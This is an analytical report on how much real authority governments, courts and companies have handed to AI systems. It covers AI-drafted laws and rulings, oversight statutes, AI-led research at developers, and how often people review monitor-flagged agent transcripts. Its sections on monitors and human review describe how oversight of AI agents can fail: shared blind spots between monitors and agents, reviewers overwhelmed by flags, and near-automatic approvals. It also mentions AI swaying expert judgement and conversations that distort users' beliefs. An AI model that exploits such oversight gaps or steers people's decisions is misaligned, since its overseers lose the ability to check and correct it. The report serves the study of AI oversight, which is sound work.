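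An adult can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. At 20 seconds per name, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people who were not militants.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are specific and broadly agree, but they are anonymous, and outsiders have no approval records to compare them with. Timestamps on those records would show how quickly targets were approved.

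### Laws, ministers and judgments

Governments have announced far more about AI in lawmaking than anyone has documented. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up an office to help write and update laws with AI, which it expected to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. That June it announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. Neither announcement shows how often ministers follow the AI's advice.

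Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had been helping citizens use a government website, and Rama said it would make tenders free of corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he kept formal authority. There is little public evidence that Diella has decided any tenders. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders, which is a reason to ask who can change a system's instructions.

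Diella is a new office that received a title before it had any known power, which reverses the usual pattern of an old office keeping its title after losing its power. Counting AI ministers would therefore be a poor way to measure how much AI governs, and AI's influence is more likely to grow in ministries where the software has no title.

Evidence of actual use comes mostly from the United States. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a government team had built an AI tool to find federal regulations to abolish. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in less than two weeks, or more than 100 each working day. An employee said the tool had misread the law several times. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the transportation department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had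 already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. An official had told staff a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

Officials who use AI to write first drafts faster keep their authority if they spend the time saved on checking those drafts. To find out whether they do, an observer would have to compare the AI's draft with the final rule. A case in Brazil shows why disclosure matters. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters, and the councillor who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The law may have been good, but the other councillors had not known there was anything unusual to check.

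Courts offer better evidence because judges have to publish their reasons. In 2025 a British tax judge disclosed in a ruling that he had used AI to summarise documents, and said the decision was his own. That summer, two American federal judges withdrew rulings. They later confirmed that staff had used AI tools to draft them and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. In Georgia, an appeals court threw out a divorce order because it relied on cases that did not exist. One side's lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

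An invented case works like an accidental seeded-flaw test, because a judge who looks up the citation will catch it and one who signs without looking probably won't. Nobody knows how many invented citations judges have caught, so a catch rate can't be calculated from these rulings. This sign will also become rarer as models invent fewer citations, whether or not judges read more carefully.

### The duty to keep a human in charge

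To prevent such failures, many laws require a person to oversee the algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the system, and others require that officials' involvement be meaningful. Green found that the evidence did not support the policies' underlying assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame to front-line staff.

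Green wants agencies to show, before they use a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review. This seems right for systems like Robodebt, where no caseworker had the authority to fix the main flaw. Green may be too pessimistic about tasks whose answers people can check, such as sorting phishing emails, where reviewers with AI have done better than reviewers without it.

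Courts can also consider who actually makes a decision, not just who signs it. In December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a German credit-scoring agency, which argued that it made no decisions because banks made the loans. The court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This comes close to a legal test of real authority, but someone still has to prove how strongly the bank relies on the score.

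The EU's AI Act includes the most detailed oversight duty so far. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, welfare and courts, must design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Public bodies must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require public bodies to publish how often overseers intervene. It also doesn't cover military systems.

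Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of the delay could fairly say that the technical standards were not ready. But the delay also gives officials more than another year to get used to these systems before anyone has to show that oversight works.

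The duty may also not cover the kind of system that has caused the best-documented problems. Martínez Garay reads the Act's definition of AI as covering only systems that can adapt after deployment, which would exclude VioGén. That reading is debatable, because the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt. But a formula as simple as Robodebt's would almost certainly fall outside the definition, so a government could avoid the duty by using a simpler tool.

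### What governments do not publish

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, suggest looking for institutional drift in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. These public records are easy to get, but the researchers rate them as only moderately informative and have not tested their methods on real cases. Many of the most informative traces, such as system logs, belong to companies or agencies. Bollinger and colleagues also recommend watching how people respond to an AI system as well as what the system does, which these public records would not show.

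The American and British governments publish lists of the AI systems they use. The entries describe each system's purpose and some of its safeguards, but they don't routinely report how often staff reject its output. The monthly VioGén reports that the Valencia researchers examined gave assessments by province, risk level and police force, but not the share that officers had changed.

No government appears to publish regular figures for any important AI system on how many recommendations the system made, how many of those officials changed and in which direction, and how long officials spent on each. An observer would also need the results of tests that deliberately plant flaws to see whether officials catch them, and the dates when a recommendation became the default or an official first had to justify departing from it. For rules and judgments, it would be most useful to also publish the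 AI's draft beside the final text.

Privacy and security would justify withholding some of this, especially in policing and war, but totals and averages don't identify individuals. The Catalan government already publishes anonymised data on RisCanvi that outside researchers can analyse, and the Valencia report recommends doing the same for VioGén. Spain's interior ministry presumably holds much of the data it would need, because officers enter their answers and any change to the score in the ministry's system.

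## What do the signs show in companies that use AI?

Companies had a version of this problem long before AI, because their owners often could not control the managers who ran them. Today the most detailed figures come from AI developers, where AI agents write most of the code. Safety reviewers at Anthropic read roughly one in a million of its agents' transcripts. Work and checking have clearly moved to AI at these companies, but the published figures provide much less evidence about who makes the decisions.

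### Owners without control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classed a company as controlled by its managers if no shareholder or small group held enough shares to dominate it, which they took to be roughly 20%. By this test, managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's assets. For example, the largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned less than 1% of it.

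Shareholders still had the right to elect the directors, but someone with a few hundred shares could not change the result by attending the meeting. Most people therefore either ignored it or signed a proxy, a form that lets somebody else cast their votes. The managers decided who collected the proxies, so in practice they chose the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

The size of the largest stake is a useful indicator because it can shrink years before a dispute reveals who is in charge. But it shows only whether owners could easily act, and a family can hide a large stake behind trusts and holding companies. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out in 1974 that Berle and Means had firm evidence of management control for only 22% of the companies they studied, and had presumed it for the others they classed as management-controlled.

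It is also unclear how much the owners lost. Demsetz and Lehn (1985) found no link between a company's ownership concentration and its profitability in a sample of 511 large American companies. Managers may have wanted much the same as shareholders, or feared a takeover if they did badly. Investors may also have spread their shares most widely where close supervision was least useful.

Later researchers found that scattered ownership was less common than Berle and Means had suggested. La Porta and colleagues (1999) found that only about a third of the largest companies in 27 rich economies had no dominant owner. Even in the United States, Holderness (2009) found that 96% of a sample of listed companies had a shareholder who owned at least 5% of the stock. Many such shareholders are funds investing other people's savings. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) estimated that three fund managers, BlackRock,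 Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. So some of the power that company managers gained has passed to fund managers rather than back to the people whose savings they invest.

OpenAI's board had the formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but not enough power to keep him out. After it dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff could overrule the board because the company needed them. If AI agents can do most of their work, a similar threat may be much less effective, whether they side with the board or against it.

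### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Pistillo and colleagues call this process "handoff" in the Apollo Research report and track it separately for doing the work, reviewing that work and making decisions.

Of these signs, the share of work done by AI has changed the most. Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's production code. By the second quarter of 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. By November it wrote more than 90% of the code that staff merged into the codebase. This measure is now close to 100%, so it can't give much more warning. It was always a weak guide to who holds authority, because an engineer who specifies a program carefully and tests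 it can let Claude write every line and still control what the program does.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday in September, and 5.7 by November. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that running time is not output. The ratio may be more useful as a sign of overload. At the November level, if checking the agents' work took only a tenth as long as their running time, each researcher would need about four and a half hours a day for it.

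The agents' abilities are still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that involve running models efficiently.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how independently Claude works, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" level, Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction. At the next level, "AI leads", it does most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

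The change may have been less sudden than these figures suggest. A task counts as AI-led only once it crosses a boundary, so if many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across. In August more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, with at least 64% one level below "leads", so the AI-led share could jump again.

Claude also did the grading. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, Claude examined how staff had done them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. This is a reasonable way to grade so many tasks, but a new grading model could change the figure even if the work stayed the same, as it could with ratings of democracy. If people graded a few hundred of the same tasks, Anthropic would know how far to trust the result.

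The overall share of tasks that AI leads can also hide areas where it has taken over completely. Suppose a company has 100 lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks. It might lead two or three tasks in every line, with people closely involved in all of them. Or it might lead every task in 26 lines and none in the other 74. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

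### Which decisions people keep

Pistillo and colleagues find that decision-making has moved to AI the least and that senior people still make the consequential choices, although they open by warning that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also says that people set the company's research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". Anthropic told investors in November that it might require human approval for certain decisions, but did not say which ones.

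These statements describe formal authority. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the company wrote that a person's only meaningful role was setting the direction. Someone who thought independently about the question before choosing it would have had a good deal of authority over the project, while someone who picked from the agents' own shortlist might have had very little.

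AI may soon strongly influence such choices simply because its advice is good. Anthropic tested Claude against its researchers at picking the next step at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has less reason to investigate for herself as her adviser gets better. In the trial with the hidden coin, experts took the agent's side 86% of the time, even though it was no better than the alternative.

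Companies also have a strong reason to remove the steps that people still do. Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for a person. Doubling Claude's speed would shorten a session by only 10%, while removing the wait would shorten it by 80%. As AI does more of the work, the remaining human decisions look more like the cause of delay.

### One transcript in a million

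Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Human safety reviewers read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in every one to two million of the total. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors escalate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' transcripts, although the two companies may count differently.

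A share this low sounds like lost control, but it does not prove it. Much depends on how the monitors choose the 50. The chance that a person catches a dangerous transcript is

$$P = m \times s \times h$$

where $m$ is the chance that a monitor flags it, $s$ is the chance that a flagged transcript is among the 50 that people read, and $h$ is the chance that the reader recognises the problem. If these are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, people catch 68% of dangerous transcripts. If they are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, people catch 2.5%. Reviewers read 50 transcripts a week in both cases. If the company picked the 50 at random from the flagged ones, $s$ would be only one in 2,000.

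The 50 also leave out most of the people who see what agents do. Engineers read some of their own agents' code and notice when it fails. A separate monitor checks actions before they happen. In August it checked more than a billion and blocked about one in 47,000. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the share for the whole company could be higher or lower.

Nobody outside the companies has good estimates of all three important numbers, $m$, $s$ and $h$. Apollo has tested both companies' AI monitors by planting problems in real transcripts, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who read what the monitors pass on. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not evaluated this human review extensively, and OpenAI lists standards for its reviewers as future work. The monitors may also share blind spots with the agents, particularly if the same company trained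 both.

A surge in flags could also overwhelm human reviewers, a weakness that would not show in an average week. If an incident produced 5,000 urgent flags, reading them at 50 a week would take almost two years. A company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency, but it would need to find them quickly.

### What the companies publish

Pistillo and colleagues propose seven measures, mostly of review and decision-making because those are still changing. Companies publish some of them in part.

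| Question | Proposed measure | Published so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does review work? | Share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss | Tests of monitors, none of people |
| How fast do people respond? | Time from an agent's action to the remedy | Anthropic: nearly all reviews within a week. OpenAI: times for single incidents |
| How independently do agents work? | Automation level for each kind of task | Anthropic: overall shares. OpenAI: success rates for each kind of task |
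| What can agents use without asking? | Computing power they can assign themselves | No regular figure |
| Which decisions are reserved for people? | A list of them | No full list |
| Do people judge the proposals? | Share of planted bad proposals that people reject | No figure |
| Do the limits hold? | A description of every reserved decision that an agent made | Some incident reports |

Response time is probably the easiest of these to publish regularly, and it would increase as reviewers fell behind. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the problem within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A measure that ended when the person began looking would have missed most of the delay.

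The last three measures in the table matter most for real authority but are the least complete. A company could easily publish its list of reserved decisions. The list would not show who actually makes those decisions, but outsiders could see if it got shorter.

Outsiders have begun to check some of the companies' claims. In a May review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

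Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

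When the estimates are this far apart, some may cross a threshold while others do not. The company therefore has to decide beforehand whether it will act when the middle estimate crosses the threshold or when the highest one does. Otherwise it can argue about the method while the change continues.

Readers also have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help competitors. The reason is believable, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed. But *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also described computing power as one of the easiest things to verify. Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check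 of how much computing power went to safety dropped out of the assessment midway.

### Boards, shareholder votes and purchasing

Other companies publish far less. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025, and 57% said their organisations used agents for multi-stage work. Anthropic sells such agents, and a company's use of one for a task does not show who makes the decisions.

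A few boards have given AI a seat. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed a system called SKAI as a voting member of its board. Like Albania's AI minister, SKAI received a title before anyone could show that it had influence. An AI system that summarises the board's papers probably has more influence, because directors who read only the summary can't object to what it leaves out. A company could measure how much directors rely on the summaries by recording how often they open the full papers.

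Shareholder votes provide better evidence, because American funds have to publish how they vote. Many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that study thousands of company meetings a year. In *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018), Doyle identified 175 asset managers that had voted with the largest adviser, ISS, more than 95% of the time. He wrote for a business group critical of proxy advisers. Much of this agreement is also unsurprising, because most proposals are routine and ISS tailors its advice to clients' own policies.

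Malenko and Shen (2016) separated ISS's influence on shareholders from mere agreement with them. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined executives' pay more closely when a company's returns fell below a cut-off. Companies just above and just below it were nearly identical, but those just below were more likely to get a negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation lowered shareholders' support by about 25 percentage points. The cut-off worked much like the coin in Anthropic's trial, without anyone having to set up an experiment.

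AI could make this kind of study harder. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm announced that it was dropping outside proxy advisers and would use an in-house AI system to help with its votes at American companies. Its clients may get more independent voting than when many funds followed the same adviser. But researchers can't compare the public votes with a private system's recommendations, as they can with ISS's, so they lose the most useful evidence about who decided the votes.

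In purchasing, AI sometimes makes decisions that nobody was making before. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and used to give about a fifth of them standard terms with little or no negotiation. In a Canadian trial in 2021, Walmart let a chatbot negotiate with 89 of them within limits set by its buyers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64%, saving 1.5% on average. The buyers kept all the authority they had been using, and they could take the work back or change the limits. A stronger warning sign would be if the system started proposing its own limits and the buyers stopped questioning them.

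### What users let agents do

Claude Code normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Approval that people give almost automatically can look like more protection than it provides. Anthropic introduced a mode in which an AI classifier approves the safer actions and blocks the riskier ones, which at least made the shift away from human approval visible.

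Users can also let the agent act without asking for approval. In its early 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users did this in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be better supervision. Oversight would therefore appear to collapse if measured only by approvals, but to improve if measured only by interruptions. People who keep using the tool may also have differed from the others from the start.

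The longest stretches of work an AI does without intervention can grow quickly while the typical stretch stays the same. The Decoder reports that Claude Code's median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. Anthropic also found, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, that the estimated value of the typical task users handed over rose by about 25%. An organisation watching for loss of control should therefore look at its longest and most valuable tasks separately.

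### When people hand over their own judgement

Most people use AI in conversation and usually stay involved. In a Stanford study described by Webull, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of their conversations with Claude and typically adapted its answers instead of copying them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to rate whether each of 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service could lead someone to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to Claude, or act against their own values. Some people repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and seemed to send them unchanged. Some later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

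Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A service with a million conversations a day would still have about 770 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

These rates are per conversation, not per person. If the severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one in five chance of at least one. If they cluster among a small group of vulnerable users, far fewer people are affected, but each much more often. The study rated each conversation separately, so its results don't show how the cases are distributed among users.

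Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though they do not claim to know why. The trend comes only from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, and the kind of people who do so may have changed. Users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on user satisfaction to detect the problem could easily miss it.

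The sample covers one company's consumer product, and the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards. Their definition of disempowerment is also narrower than a loss of real authority, because it excludes deference if a person's beliefs stay accurate and their actions still fit their values. An analyst who accepted one of two defensible methods because an AI agent recommended it would probably not count as a severe case, or as a case at all. AI could therefore have a large influence on decisions at work even with rates below one in a thousand.
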